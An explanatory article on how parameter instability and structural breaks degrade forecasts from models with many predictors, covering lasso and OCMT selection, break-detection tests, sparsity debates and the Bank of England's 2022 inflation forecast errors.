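# Parameter instability and regime change in forecasting models with many predictors

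## What are parameter instability and regime change, and why do they spoil forecasts?

A forecasting model is an equation that links a target, such as next quarter's inflation, to predictors, which are variables the forecaster can already observe. The forecaster estimates the equation's parameters from past data and then applies them to the latest figures. Parameter instability is any change over time in those parameters, whether in the coefficients on the predictors, the intercept, or the variance of whatever the equation leaves unexplained. By the 1940s economists were already asking whether equations fitted to peacetime data could forecast a war economy, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) still lists changing economic relationships first among three reasons why models fail. Large data sets have made the problem harder, because a model with hundreds of predictors has many parameters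 to re-estimate from the few observations that follow a change.

### Coefficients with dates

The usual starting point is the predictive regression. With N candidate predictors and T periods of data, it reads

$$y_{t+1} = a_t + b_{1t}x_{1t} + \dots + b_{Nt}x_{Nt} + u_{t+1}$$

where y is the target, the x's are the predictors, a is the intercept, the b's are the coefficients and u is the error. A textbook regression has no subscript t on a and b, so every period shares the same values. Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023), in *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, keep the dates on the coefficients and give two examples of how one might move. It may vary continuously, as a fixed value plus a random disturbance each period, or it may hold one value until some date and then jump to another.

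A structural break is a lasting jump in the parameters, and its size is the difference between their values before and after the jump. Drift means frequent small changes, as when a coefficient rises gradually from 0.5 to 0.8 over twenty years. A regime is a stretch of time over which the parameters stay constant. Regimes may recur. If an economy returns to a high-inflation regime that it left decades ago, the observations from that earlier period become useful again.

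A signal is a predictor that affects the target in at least some periods. A pseudo-signal has no effect of its own but correlates with a signal, so it can look useful while that correlation holds.

A location shift is a structural break in the average level of the target, and it harms forecasts differently from a change in slopes. Suppose a single predictor, x, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the forecaster knows the old parameters exactly. If the intercept rises by 2, forecasts are too low by 2 on average until the forecaster changes the model. If the slope rises by 2 instead, forecasts miss by an average of 2x, so they are too low when x is positive, too high when x is negative, and right on average. Either change adds 4 to the mean squared error, but only the location shift produces errors that lean persistently to one side. If the predictor's mean is not zero, a slope change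 is also a location shift because it changes the target's mean. For example, when the predictor averages 5, a rise of 0.4 in the slope raises the target's mean by 2.

### An average that straddles a break

The damage is easiest to see in a model with no predictors, which forecasts the average of past observations. Suppose the target has a mean of 2 for 80 periods, then a location shift raises its mean to 6 for the next 20. The full-sample average is (80 × 2 + 20 × 6) / 100 = 2.8. The next outcome will be around 6, so the forecast is too low by about 3.2.

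The expected error shrinks slowly after the regime changes. After m periods in the new regime it is 4 × 80 / (80 + m), so it takes 80 periods, or twenty years of quarterly data, to fall from 4 to 2.

Forecasters usually score a method by its mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the target fluctuates independently around its mean with a variance of 1, the forecast of 2.8 has an expected squared error of about 11.25, compared with 1 for a forecast equal to the new mean. Squaring weights large errors heavily, so one unrecognised location shift can dominate a method's record over a long period.

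The average in this example comes from an expanding window, which keeps every past observation and adds new ones as they arrive. Econometricians also call this recursive estimation. A rolling window keeps a fixed length, such as the latest 120 months, and drops the oldest month when a new one arrives. Down-weighting keeps old observations in the sample but gives them less influence. A rolling window of 20 periods would hold only the new regime here, but its average would use a fifth of the data. This makes it hard to choose how much history to give up for relevance.

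With many predictors, ordinary least squares estimates become erratic, and once predictors outnumber observations, there is no unique solution. The lasso deals with this by adding to the sum of squared errors a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients. Pesaran and Smith (2024) explain in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* that this penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso selects predictors while it estimates. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients instead and keeps every predictor, many with coefficients close to zero. In One Covariate at a time Multiple Testing (OCMT), the forecaster runs a separate regression for each predictor, with no penalty, and keeps those whose t-statistics pass a critical value that rises with the number of predictors.

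Principal components are a few weighted averages of the predictors that capture as much of their joint movement as possible. The forecaster regresses the target on these averages, which estimate factors, the unobserved series that drive many predictors at once. A predictor's coefficient on a factor is called its loading.

In their standard form, all these methods give an observation from thirty years ago the same weight as last month's, so they can blend regimes as the simple average does. Chudik and colleagues note that the usual theoretical case for penalised regression requires both the coefficients and the correlations among the predictors to stay constant.

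### How common instability is

In the early 1990s nobody had systematically checked how widespread the problem was. Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, collected 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money. They paired each series with each of the other 75, which gave 5,700 small equations, each forecasting a target from six lags of itself and six lags of one predictor.

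Stock and Watson then applied three families of tests. The first tests for coefficients that vary randomly, and the second for a single break at an unknown date. The third accumulates the model's errors over time and responds mainly to shifts in the intercept. They ran all the tests on pairs at the 10% level, so about one stable equation in ten should fail by chance. They rejected stability in more than 70% of the pairs with one test for randomly varying coefficients, and in roughly 60% with the single-break test. The estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81, and at the edges of the range they searched.

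The 5,700 pairs share the same 76 series, so they provide much less independent evidence than 5,700 unrelated pairs would. Results were also more mixed for single series, which Stock and Watson forecast from their own past alone. The single-break test rejected stability for half of them at the 5% level, including every interest rate and every inflation series, while other tests rejected far less often. The journal version, *Evidence on structural instability in macroeconomic time series relations* (1996), reports "substantial instability in a significant fraction" of the models. Later writers tend to state this more strongly. Chudik and colleagues cite the article for breaks in "a large majority" of economic time series regressions, which fits the pairs better than the single series. Rossi (2021), in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, cites it together with later work by Stock and Watson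 as evidence of instability across a wide variety of macroeconomic and financial series.

Over the full sample, the oil price helped to predict only 23% of the other series, yet the single-break test rejected stability in 61% of its pairings. Stock and Watson took such results as a sign that a predictor may work for some years even if it is useless on average. Across all pairs, the predictor was statistically significant in the full sample in 58% of cases, but adding it improved forecasts made with an expanding window after 1978 in only 38%. They read this gap as further evidence of instability.

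Knowing that coefficients change did not make it easy to improve forecasts. Stock and Watson ran sixteen models on every pair of variables, and the most accurate one used either fixed coefficients or an expanding window in 57% of cases. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients were the most accurate in only 10%.

### Why forecasts fail badly

Most parameter changes do modest harm to forecasts. In severe cases, known as forecast failure, errors are much larger than the model's past fit would suggest. Michael Clements and David Hendry set out to explain these cases in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*. They assume that the economy shifts at unanticipated times, the data are inaccurate, and every model is wrong in ways its builder does not know.

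On their account, using the wrong model explains little of forecast failure. If a forecaster leaves out a relevant predictor, the intercept absorbs the missing variable's average effect while the regime lasts. The forecasts are less precise than they could be, but about as precise as the in-sample fit suggested. If instead the equation is exactly correct but the target's mean shifts the day after estimation, every later forecast is biased by the size of the shift.

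Hendry and Doornik (1997), in *The Implications for Econometric Modelling of Forecast Failure*, attribute forecast failure more to unmodelled shifts in deterministic factors (mainly intercepts and trends) than to misspecification, collinearity or an excess of parameters. They add that failure depends only on events in the forecast period, so forecasters cannot predict it from the estimation sample. Hendry (2000) reached a similar conclusion by classifying the possible sources of forecast error without assuming a particular model.

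Many macroeconomic models make matters worse because they are built to pull forecasts towards a long-run average, which is the wrong average after a location shift. David Hendry and John Muellbauer, in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?*, give the example of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, whose five-year-ahead forecasts of productivity growth were too high for a decade.

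Stock and Watson's results do not fit this account well. Their tests on accumulated errors rarely rejected stability, and they concluded that intercept shifts were not a major feature of their data. This may be partly because they had converted most of the series to changes or growth rates, which turns a one-off jump in the level of a series into a single odd observation. The two lines of work also measure different things. A count of unstable equations counts a small break the same as a huge one, whereas Clements and Hendry were explaining the largest forecast errors. A few location shifts could cause most of those errors even if the typical break is in the slopes.

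### The Bank of England's forecast of February 2022

UK inflation was 5.4% in December 2021, against a target of 2%. According to Pesaran and Smith, the Bank of England forecast in February 2022 that inflation would peak at 7.1% in the second quarter and fall to 5.5% by the first quarter of 2023. Inflation in that quarter was 10.2%. The headline table in the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report February 2022* (2022) gives a forecast of 5.2% for the same quarter, assuming that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected. The 5.5% probably comes from the Bank's alternative projection, which held rates constant at 0.5%, since Pesaran and Smith's figure for early 2024, 2.6%, matches that projection. The forecast was therefore too low by 4.7 or 5 percentage points, depending on which projection is used.

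Parameter instability cannot explain all of it. The forecast assumed that energy prices would follow futures markets for six months and then stay flat, but Russia invaded Ukraine later that month and energy prices jumped. A jump that large in a predictor would have ruined the forecast even if the coefficients had been constant. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's typical error one year ahead (the square root of its MSFE) rose from 0.64 points in 2015–19 to 4.60 between mid-2021 and the third quarter of 2023. The European Central Bank and Sweden's Riksbank did slightly worse over the later period, and Bernanke concluded that global shocks were the main cause.

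The later errors look more like a change in behaviour. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) grew out of Bernanke's recommendations. According to Central Banking's *BoE's new forecast evaluation unpacks causes of errors*, it attributes the early underestimates to energy and export prices, and those after the peak to second-round effects, such as wage rises, that the Bank had not fully modelled. Eastern Eye reports that since mid-2021 inflation had averaged nearly two percentage points above forecast, and wage growth almost three. A location shift would produce persistent errors in one direction, but so could a series of shocks that all pushed prices up.

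Much of the argument afterwards was about which years of data to use. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 23 May, the chair, Harriett Baldwin, asked whether the Bank of England, which is more than 300 years old, looked at only the last 30 years. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, said no, but defended building the baseline forecast on the three decades of inflation targeting. He argued that the target had changed how people set prices and wages, and that the 1970s had no such anchor. On this view, data from before the target would come from another regime.

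Pill acknowledged that this choice had a drawback, because the 30 years of data contained no shocks of comparable size. He said that adding even a year of new data would not fundamentally change the model, and that the Bank had "only one observation" of an inflation-targeting Britain with inflation at 10%.

Critics responded at a second hearing on 5 July, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Charles Bean, a former member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, thought it highly likely that models calibrated on a tranquil period would be little help with such shocks, and wanted the Bank to consult research from the 1970s and 1980s. Stephen King of HSBC was more ambivalent, because a model estimated on recent decades all but rules out other scenarios, but the economy of the 1970s had a different structure. Sushil Wadhwani, another former rate-setter, favoured a weighted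 average of two forecasts, one based on the recent period and one on the older period. Wadhwani reasoned that if people no longer trusted inflation to return to target, the recent sample would understate inflationary pressure, while the older one would very probably overstate it.

Hendry and Muellbauer also think the 1970s were relevant, but their figures suggest that samples with and without that decade would both need adjusting. Energy's role in the UK economy was 50% larger in 1973 than it is now, so a given rise in energy prices should raise inflation less today. The share of price inflation that passes into wages appears to depend on how high inflation is. They put it close to 100% in the 1970s, at 90% in 2022 and at 60% in 2023. If that is right, a sample drawn only from years of low inflation contains very little information about how wages respond when inflation reaches 10%.

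## Why does having many predictors make the problem harder?

After a structural break, a forecaster with a hundred candidate predictors has only a few new observations with which to re-estimate the coefficients and work out again which predictors matter. Keeping the older data provides more observations, but mixing regimes can make the wrong predictors look useful.

### Too few observations after a break

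Suppose the parameters are stable and only s of the N candidates are signals. The lasso's squared estimation error, summed over all the coefficients, is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2 s \log N}{n}$$

where σ² is the variance of the regression error and n is the number of observations used. If the forecaster already knew the signals, and they were uncorrelated with a variance of 1, least squares would have an error of about σ²s/n. The factor log N is the price of having to find them. Rinaldo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Localizing Changes in High-Dimensional Regression Models*, impose a similar condition on data with breaks. For a given number of breaks, each regime must last for a number of periods at least proportional to the number of signals times slightly more than a logarithm.

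Under this formula, adding candidates raises the error slowly, since going from 100 to 1,000 raises log N only from 4.6 to 6.9. Losing observations raises it much faster. Suppose there are 440 months of data, a break 40 months ago, five signals among 100 candidates and an error variance of 1. If the constant of proportionality is also 1, the squared error is about 0.05 with all the data and 0.58 with the last 40 months.

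Using all the data biases the estimates toward the old regime, which accounts for 400 of the 440 months. If the predictors are uncorrelated, each estimate misses about 91% of the change in its coefficient. Discarding the old data removes this bias but adds noise, so it is worthwhile only if each of the five coefficients changed by more than about 0.36. If the signals were known in advance, the threshold would be about 0.17. These numbers are rough, but they illustrate why a break that is worth acting on in a small model may not be in a large one. The forecaster also has to guess whether the break exceeds the threshold because, as Pesaran and Smith point out, the size of a recent break may be hard to estimate even when its date is easy to find.

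### Any of the coefficients may have changed

Discarding old data loses useful information if most coefficients stayed the same. If only one changed, a forecaster who knew which one could re-estimate it and keep the full history for the rest. But any subset may have changed, and even 20 predictors have more than a million possible subsets. Testing 100 stable coefficients separately at the 5% level produces about five false alarms on average, while a single joint test can miss a change in one coefficient because of the noise in the other 99 estimates.

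Breaks of the same overall size can also differ in how much of the model the forecaster has to re-estimate. Rinaldo and colleagues measure the size of a break by the square root of the sum of squared changes in the coefficients. On this measure, a change of 1 in a single coefficient equals a change of 0.1 in each of 100 coefficients, but the forecaster could repair the first by re-estimating one coefficient and would have to re-estimate all 100 after the second.

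The relations among the predictors can also change. A data set with 130 predictors has 8,385 pairwise correlations, and a recession or a new monetary policy could alter many of them at once. Rinaldo and colleagues assume that the predictors' variances and correlations never change. Chudik and colleagues drop that assumption, which matters a great deal for selecting predictors.

### What a full-sample regression estimates

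Let x be the list of predictors, each with a mean of zero, and let β be the list of their true coefficients. Both β and the predictors' covariance matrix Σ may change over time:

$$y_{t+1} = x_t'\beta_t + u_{t+1}, \qquad \Sigma_t = E(x_t x_t')$$

Least squares chooses the single set of coefficients b that satisfies

$$\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t x_t'\right) b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t y_{t+1}$$

Now substitute the true equation for y. If the errors and the changes in β are unrelated to the predictors, then in a long sample the left-hand average approaches the average of Σ, and the right-hand side approaches the average of Σβ. With a share π of the sample in regime 1 and the rest in regime 2, the estimate converges to

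$$b^* = \left[\pi\Sigma_1 + (1-\pi)\Sigma_2\right]^{-1}\left[\pi\Sigma_1\beta_1 + (1-\pi)\Sigma_2\beta_2\right]$$

If only the covariances change, the β's factor out and the regression recovers the true coefficients. If only the coefficients change, the Σ's cancel and b* is the average of the two sets of coefficients, weighted by the time spent in each regime, so a predictor that never mattered still gets a coefficient of zero. Neither result holds when both change.

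Consider two predictors with variances of 1 and a sample split into equal halves. The coefficient on x₁ is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The coefficient on x₂ is always 0. Their correlation is 0.8 in the first half and 0 in the second. The average covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it, and the average of Σβ is (1, 0.8), so

$$b_1^* = \frac{1 - 0.4\times 0.8}{1-0.4^2} \approx 0.81, \qquad b_2^* = \frac{0.8 - 0.4\times 1}{1-0.4^2} \approx 0.48$$

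| What changes at the midpoint | Pooled coefficient on x₁ | Pooled coefficient on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the coefficient on x₁ (2, then 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Only the correlation (0.8, then 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The explanation for the 0.48 starts with a regression on x₁ alone, which gives a pooled coefficient of 1. That is too low by 1 in the first half and too high by 1 in the second, so the regression leaves +x₁ unexplained in the first half and −x₁ in the second. Adding x₂ can make up part of the shortfall in the first half, where it moves with x₁, but it doesn't offset the excess in the second half, where the two are unrelated.

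Even with more data, x₂ would stay in the model, because x₂ improves the average fit. With 200 observations and an error variance of 1, its conventional t-statistic would be around 4.6. But neither predictor has any effect in the current regime, so forecasting with the pooled coefficients adds about 0.88 to the MSFE.

### Effects that cancel or fade

Pooling can also hide a predictor that matters. If a coefficient is +1 for half the sample and −1 for the other half, and the covariances are constant, its pooled value is zero however long the sample. Partial cancellation can be worse. If the coefficient is +1 for the first 60% of the sample and −0.9 for the latest 40%, the pooled value is 0.24, which has the wrong sign for the current regime. When the predictor has a variance of 1, forecasting with the pooled value adds 1.30 to the MSFE, whereas leaving the predictor out adds 0.81.

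Chudik and colleagues do not solve this problem. They define a signal by its average effect over time, so a predictor whose effects cancel exactly does not count as one. They also exclude "hidden" signals from their theory, which have a non-zero average effect but no overall covariance with the target because the effects of correlated signals offset their own. They consider such exact offsets unlikely, and an earlier version of OCMT handles them by testing in several stages.

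More commonly, a predictor has only a short-lived effect. Suppose its coefficient is 1 in 40 of 400 periods and 0 in the rest. If the error variance is 1, its t-statistic is about 6 within those 40 periods and about 2 over the full sample. With 100 candidates and a nominal 5% test, the usual OCMT critical value is about 3.5, so the full-sample test would probably leave the predictor out. This hurts forecasts if the 40 periods are the latest ones, but not if they are long past. The oil price in Stock and Watson's study may be an example.

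### Why changing correlations threaten the lasso

Even with constant coefficients, the lasso picks exactly the right predictors only under strict conditions on their correlations. The main one is the irrepresentable condition. For each predictor j that is not a signal, it requires

$$\left| r_j' R^{-1}\, \mathrm{sign}(\beta) \right| < 1$$

where R is the correlation matrix of the signals, r_j lists predictor j's correlations with them, and sign(β) records whether each signal's effect is positive or negative. In words, regress predictor j on the signals, with every variable standardised, and reverse the sign of each resulting coefficient whose signal has a negative effect. The sum must lie between −1 and 1.

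The condition arises because the lasso's penalty grows with the absolute size of each coefficient. If one unit of coefficient on a pseudo-signal can replace more than one unit spread over the true signals, using the pseudo-signal reduces the penalty, so the lasso tends to select it even in very large samples.

Pesaran and Smith work out the case of two signals. Let ρ be the correlation between them, and let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with some other predictor. If both signals have effects of the same sign, the condition is |r₁ + r₂| < 1 + ρ. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5, the condition holds when ρ is 0.2, since 1.0 is less than 1.2. It fails if ρ falls to −0.1, even though no coefficient has changed.

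A change of sign can have the same result. When the signals have opposite effects, the condition becomes |r₁ − r₂| < 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.6, r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 0.2, the same-sign condition holds (0.9 < 1.6), but the opposite-sign condition fails (0.5 > 0.4). A forecaster cannot check these conditions in practice because, as Pesaran and Smith note, doing so requires knowing which predictors are the signals.

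The condition also does not protect a regression that pools regimes. When only one predictor carries signal, the condition requires only that no other predictor be perfectly correlated with that one. The two-predictor example above meets this requirement in each half and on average. Yet in a large sample, the lasso would drop x₂ only if the penalty were heavy enough to cut the coefficient on x₁ to a third or less. The theory applies to recovering one fixed set of coefficients, which this example does not have.

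OCMT requires the number of pseudo-signals to grow more slowly than the square root of T, but it places no limit on the size of the correlations. However, it would also keep x₂, whose average covariance with the target is 0.8. Chudik and colleagues aim for a model that contains every signal and no pure noise, and they accept pseudo-signals such as x₂. Such a model can forecast well as long as the pseudo-signals keep their correlation with the signals.

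### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

Lasso theory gives little guidance on the exact size of the penalty, so forecasters usually set it by cross-validation. They divide the sample into five or ten parts, called folds, estimate the model on all but one fold, and measure its errors on the fold left out. After repeating this for every fold, they choose the penalty with the smallest average error. Pesaran and Smith note that the usual justification for cross-validation assumes independent observations and stable parameters across folds, conditions that economic data rarely satisfy.

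If cross-validation uses ten folds in time order and a break occurs just before the last, nine of the ten scores measure how well a penalty works in the old regime. Only the last fold resembles the forecaster's task, and it reflects just one break. Assigning observations to folds at random instead, as standard software does, makes prediction look easier than it is, because each model trains on months before and after those it predicts, including months from the same regime.

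In their study of UK inflation, Pesaran and Smith kept each of the ten cross-validation folds in time order. They chose a penalty for each fold and averaged the ten penalties so that the most volatile years would not dominate. The results were still uneven. For forecasts two quarters ahead, the plain lasso selected about six of 52 candidate predictors and had a typical error of 1.41 percentage points. When they forced the level and change of UK and foreign inflation into the model, the lasso brought the total to about 16 predictors and the error rose to 2.92. OCMT, given the same four variables, added one more and had an error of 1.42. A model with only those four had an error of 1.38.

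Cross-validation may not be the cause, since the plain lasso also used it and the comparison covers only 13 quarters. OCMT doesn't use cross-validation, but its selections could also change abruptly. One four-quarter-ahead version selected the same three extra predictors in every sample ending between early 2019 and early 2021. Adding one more quarter of data raised the number of extra predictors to twelve. The resulting forecast for the second quarter of 2022 was very high, and it helped give that version the lowest error at this horizon.

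### Are there only a few signals?

The lasso and OCMT assume a sparse model, in which few predictors matter. Ridge regression and principal components are better suited to a dense model, in which many predictors each matter a little. The difference affects how quickly a forecaster can recover from a break. By the rough formula above, a forecaster with 130 monthly predictors would need about two years of new data to bring the squared estimation error down to the variance of the noise if five of the predictors mattered, and about twelve years if thirty did.

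In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) used a Bayesian model in which each predictor has some probability of a non-zero coefficient. The non-zero coefficients come from a normal distribution whose variance controls how strongly the model shrinks them towards zero. Rather than fix the probability and the variance in advance, the researchers estimated both on six well-known data sets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics.

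Only one dataset, on crime in US states, was clearly sparse. For monthly growth in US industrial production, with 130 candidates, the best models used about 30 predictors. It was unclear which 30 to use, because the model never consistently excluded any candidate. Averages over many models generally forecast better than single models with five or ten predictors.

The strongest reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (Fava and Lopes, 2020), concerns the normal distribution. Fava and Lopes re-estimated the model on five of the data sets and found that it often included predictors with coefficients very close to zero. When they added two series of random numbers to the industrial production data, the model included them 12% and 21% of the time. The model selected fewer predictors with a fatter-tailed distribution, which allows a few large coefficients among many tiny ones. But neither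 version did well in their simulations, and Fava and Lopes agree that the data do not show a distinct pattern of sparsity. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can wrongly indicate that many predictors matter when a few signals correlate highly with a large group of other predictors.

Sparsity is disputed even for the crime data. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, used these data in one of three applications, and their tests tended to reject sparsity in all three. When they changed which redundant control variables they dropped, a choice that doesn't affect least squares, the lasso-based estimate of abortion's effect on murder rates ranged from −0.06 to −0.23. They studied causal effects rather than forecasts, but their result shows that a model can be sparse in one coding of the predictors and dense in another.

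Other work suggests that the strength of signals matters as well as their number. Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, show that when each signal is weak, ridge regression can beat a forecast of zero while the lasso cannot. They conclude from six economic data sets that the lasso may struggle mainly because signals are weak, and not necessarily because they are dense. *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models* (2023) reports evidence in several data sets of both a dense component and a few individual effects.

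The case for dense models is stronger for macroeconomic data, though not decisive. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) says that sparse methods see limited use in this field because the predictors move together so strongly. Sparse models also did badly in *Scalable estimation of VARMA models* (2026), on a panel of closely linked series with a daily cycle. Their one-step errors were about a third larger than those of the best dense model, and cross-validation always chose the weakest penalty available. That paper limits its conclusion to data of this type.

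Whether a sparse or dense model forecasts better may depend on the regime. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, compared sparse and dense versions of a model of the US economy and found that neither was best for every variable or throughout the period. In *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2019), making large models sparse often improved forecasts, but sparse models tended to do worse in recessions. Their central forecasts did not deteriorate, so the paper suggests that their forecast ranges were too narrow for turbulent times.

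A model can use the wrong predictors and still forecast well while a regime lasts. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) shows that when a few hidden factors drive all the predictors, several non-overlapping sets of them can forecast about equally well, so the lasso may forecast well even with the wrong coefficients. A forecaster has little reason to prefer one set to another until the correlations among the predictors change, when only some of the sets may fail.

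### The open question

Pesaran and Smith end their study with a list of remaining challenges. The first is "How to allow for regime change and parameter instability" in high-dimensional data, and the second is how to choose the data sample. They provisionally advise using a long history to select predictors, then considering separately which observations to use for estimating the coefficients, perhaps with shorter windows or down-weighting. They know of no fully satisfactory way to choose the window or the weights. In their own inflation forecasts, they used the full sample for both steps because they wanted the high inflation of the 1980s to inform the coefficients as well as the selection.

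## How can a break be detected when there are more predictors than observations?

Before forecasters can treat data from before a structural break differently, they have to find out whether and when a break occurred. Classical tests fit the model separately on each side of a candidate date, which isn't possible with ordinary least squares if either side has fewer observations than predictors. Later methods use the lasso on each side instead, or look for changes without estimating the coefficients. Dating a break doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because there may be too few observations after it to re-estimate the model.

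### Tests for small models

Gregory Chow proposed the basic test in 1960, for a break at a date the researcher already suspects. The researcher estimates the regression once on the whole sample and once on each side of the date. If the regression has k coefficients, including the intercept, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(T - 2k)}$$

where S is the sum of squared errors of the pooled regression, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two sides. Splitting the sample never raises the total squared error, and F measures whether the reduction is larger than chance would produce. With 200 observations, five coefficients, S = 220, S₁ = 100 and S₂ = 95, F is about 4.9, well above the 5% critical value of about 2.3.

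A researcher who tries every date and keeps the largest F needs a higher critical value, because some date may look like a break by chance. Donald Andrews derived such values in 1993. For five coefficients and a search over the middle 70% of the sample, the critical value is about 3.7. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that minimise the total squared error, and further tests check whether one more break would improve the fit more than chance alone would.

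All three methods apply least squares within each segment. If a segment has fewer observations than coefficients, there is no unique estimate to compare with the other segment's. With 440 months of data and 100 predictors, each side needs at least 101 months, which rules out any date in the last eight years. Chow also offered a test for a short new regime, which checks whether the old model's forecast errors are unusually large. But the old regime must have more observations than predictors. Recent least-squares tests have the same requirement. Li (2026), in *Detecting Structural Changes in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression Models*, studies many targets with few predictors and requires each segment to have at least 10% of the sample or one observation more than the number of predictors, whichever is larger.

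The tests become unreliable well before predictors outnumber observations. Gupta and Seo (2025), in *Optimal Break Tests for Large Linear Time Series Models*, simulated regressions without a break and applied Andrews's test at the 5% level. With 250 periods, the test falsely found a break in about 17% of samples with five predictors and about 42% with nine. With 500 periods and 13 predictors, the rate was about 31%. Stock and Watson's two-variable equations had 13 coefficients and about 400 months of data, so their single-break test may also have rejected stability too often. But the distortion depends on the version of the test and on the data. In autoregressions with 18 lags and 500 periods, Gupta and Seo found that Andrews's test rejected stability in fewer than 2% of samples.

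Gupta and Seo's correction uses the Wald statistic, which is closely related to Chow's F. At any date in a stable model with N coefficients, this statistic has a mean and variance of roughly N and 2N. Gupta and Seo subtract N and divide by √(2N), which keeps the statistic on the same scale however many predictors there are. Because the mean is not exactly N in short samples, they also generate artificial data sets without a break, compute the statistic in each, and subtract its mean. Finally, they adjust for a form of serial dependence that appears only when the number of predictors grows with the sample. The corrected test gave false alarms in 2.5% to 5% of samples with 500 periods, but still in 10% to 13% with 250 periods.

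The corrected test can detect breaks whose squared size, multiplied by T, is of the order of √N. For a given T, sixteen times as many predictors therefore raise the squared size needed for detection only about fourfold. But the test still fits least squares before and after each candidate break date, so N has to stay well below T.

### The lasso with one unknown break date

Lee, Seo and Shin (2012), in *The Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression with a Possible Change-Point*, allow more predictors than observations by treating the break as a second set of predictors. For a candidate date τ, the model is

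$$y_{t+1} = x_t'\beta + x_t'\delta\,1\{t<\tau\} + u_{t+1}$$

where the indicator 1{t<τ} equals 1 before τ and 0 afterwards. Here β holds the coefficients of the later regime, and δ holds the amounts by which the earlier coefficients differed from them. In practice, the researcher makes a copy of each predictor, sets the copy to zero from τ onwards, and so has 2N columns.

For each τ on a grid of dates, the researcher runs a lasso that minimises

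$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(y_{t+1} - x_t'\beta - x_t'\delta\,1\{t<\tau\}\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_j\left(s_j|\beta_j| + s_j(\tau)|\delta_j|\right)$$

where s_j and s_j(τ) are the root mean squares of predictor j and of its copy. These weights stop the lasso from favouring a column just because of its scale. The estimated break date is the τ for which the whole expression, including the penalty, is smallest. Since the penalty also applies to δ, the lasso can set every element of δ to zero, and the researcher then concludes that there was no break. This makes a separate test for a break unnecessary.

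The penalty treats the two regimes unequally. A predictor that mattered only before the break needs one non-zero coefficient, but one that matters only after it needs two, because δ has to cancel β in the earlier period. Lee and colleagues penalised the change rather than each regime's own coefficients because a change of zero corresponds to the stable model.

If few coefficients are non-zero and further conditions hold, the error in the estimated date, as a fraction of the sample, shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T, so the number of misdated periods hardly grows as the sample gets longer. The theory requires a heavier penalty the closer the search comes to the start of the sample. If the search begins 10% of the way in, and the predictors fluctuate about as much throughout, the penalty must be about three times as heavy as it would be without the copied columns. A heavier penalty makes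 the lasso miss more small changes. If the date is near the end of the sample, each copy is almost identical to its original, and the lasso has little information to separate β from δ.

Lee and colleagues studied economic growth in 80 countries with 46 columns of predictors, splitting the countries by initial income instead of splitting time by date. Letting every coefficient differ between the two groups doubled the columns to 92, more than the number of countries, so least squares had no unique solution. The lasso kept fewer predictors than it did without a split, although it had twice as many to choose from, and some of the estimated effects of education differed between poorer and richer countries. This shows that the method can work with few observations, but it is little evidence of how accurately the method dates a break in a time series.

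### Several breaks at once

A search for a single break can fail when the sample contains two. Suppose a coefficient is 0, rises to 1 for some years in the middle of the sample, and then returns to 0. Splitting the sample halfway through those years leaves the same average coefficient on both sides. Li points out that opposite changes can cancel completely when a segment spans several regimes.

Rinaldo and colleagues therefore choose all the break dates together. They divide the sample into segments I and minimise

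$$\sum_{I}\left[\sum_{t\in I}\left(y_{t+1} - x_t'\hat\beta_I\right)^2 + \gamma\right]$$

where each estimate β̂ comes from a lasso on that segment alone. The lasso's penalty is λ times the square root of the segment's length, with a minimum for very short segments, times the sum of absolute coefficients. The second penalty, γ, is a fixed charge for each segment, without which the procedure would tend to keep adding breaks.

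A sample of 440 months has 2⁴³⁹ possible segmentations, far too many to try. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving the problem for the first month, then the first two months, and so on. If the last segment of the first t months starts in month s, the months before s must have their own best segmentation, which the procedure has already found. Writing V(t) for the lowest total cost of the first t months and L(s, t) for the squared error of the segment from s to t, the rule is

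$$V(t) = \min_{s\le t}\left[V(s-1) + L(s,t) + \gamma\right]$$

The researcher therefore has to fit one lasso for each possible segment, or 97,020 lassos for 440 months. The computing time grows with the square of the sample length times the time needed for one lasso, and the researcher has to repeat all the fits for each value of λ.

In theory, λ should grow with the square root of the number of signals, because some candidate segments span a break. The penalty γ should grow with the square of the number of signals and with the number of breaks. Researchers don't know how many signals or breaks there are, so Rinaldo and colleagues choose λ and γ by cross-validation. They estimate the model on odd-numbered periods and measure its errors on even-numbered ones. Like random folds, this split may make prediction look easier than it is.

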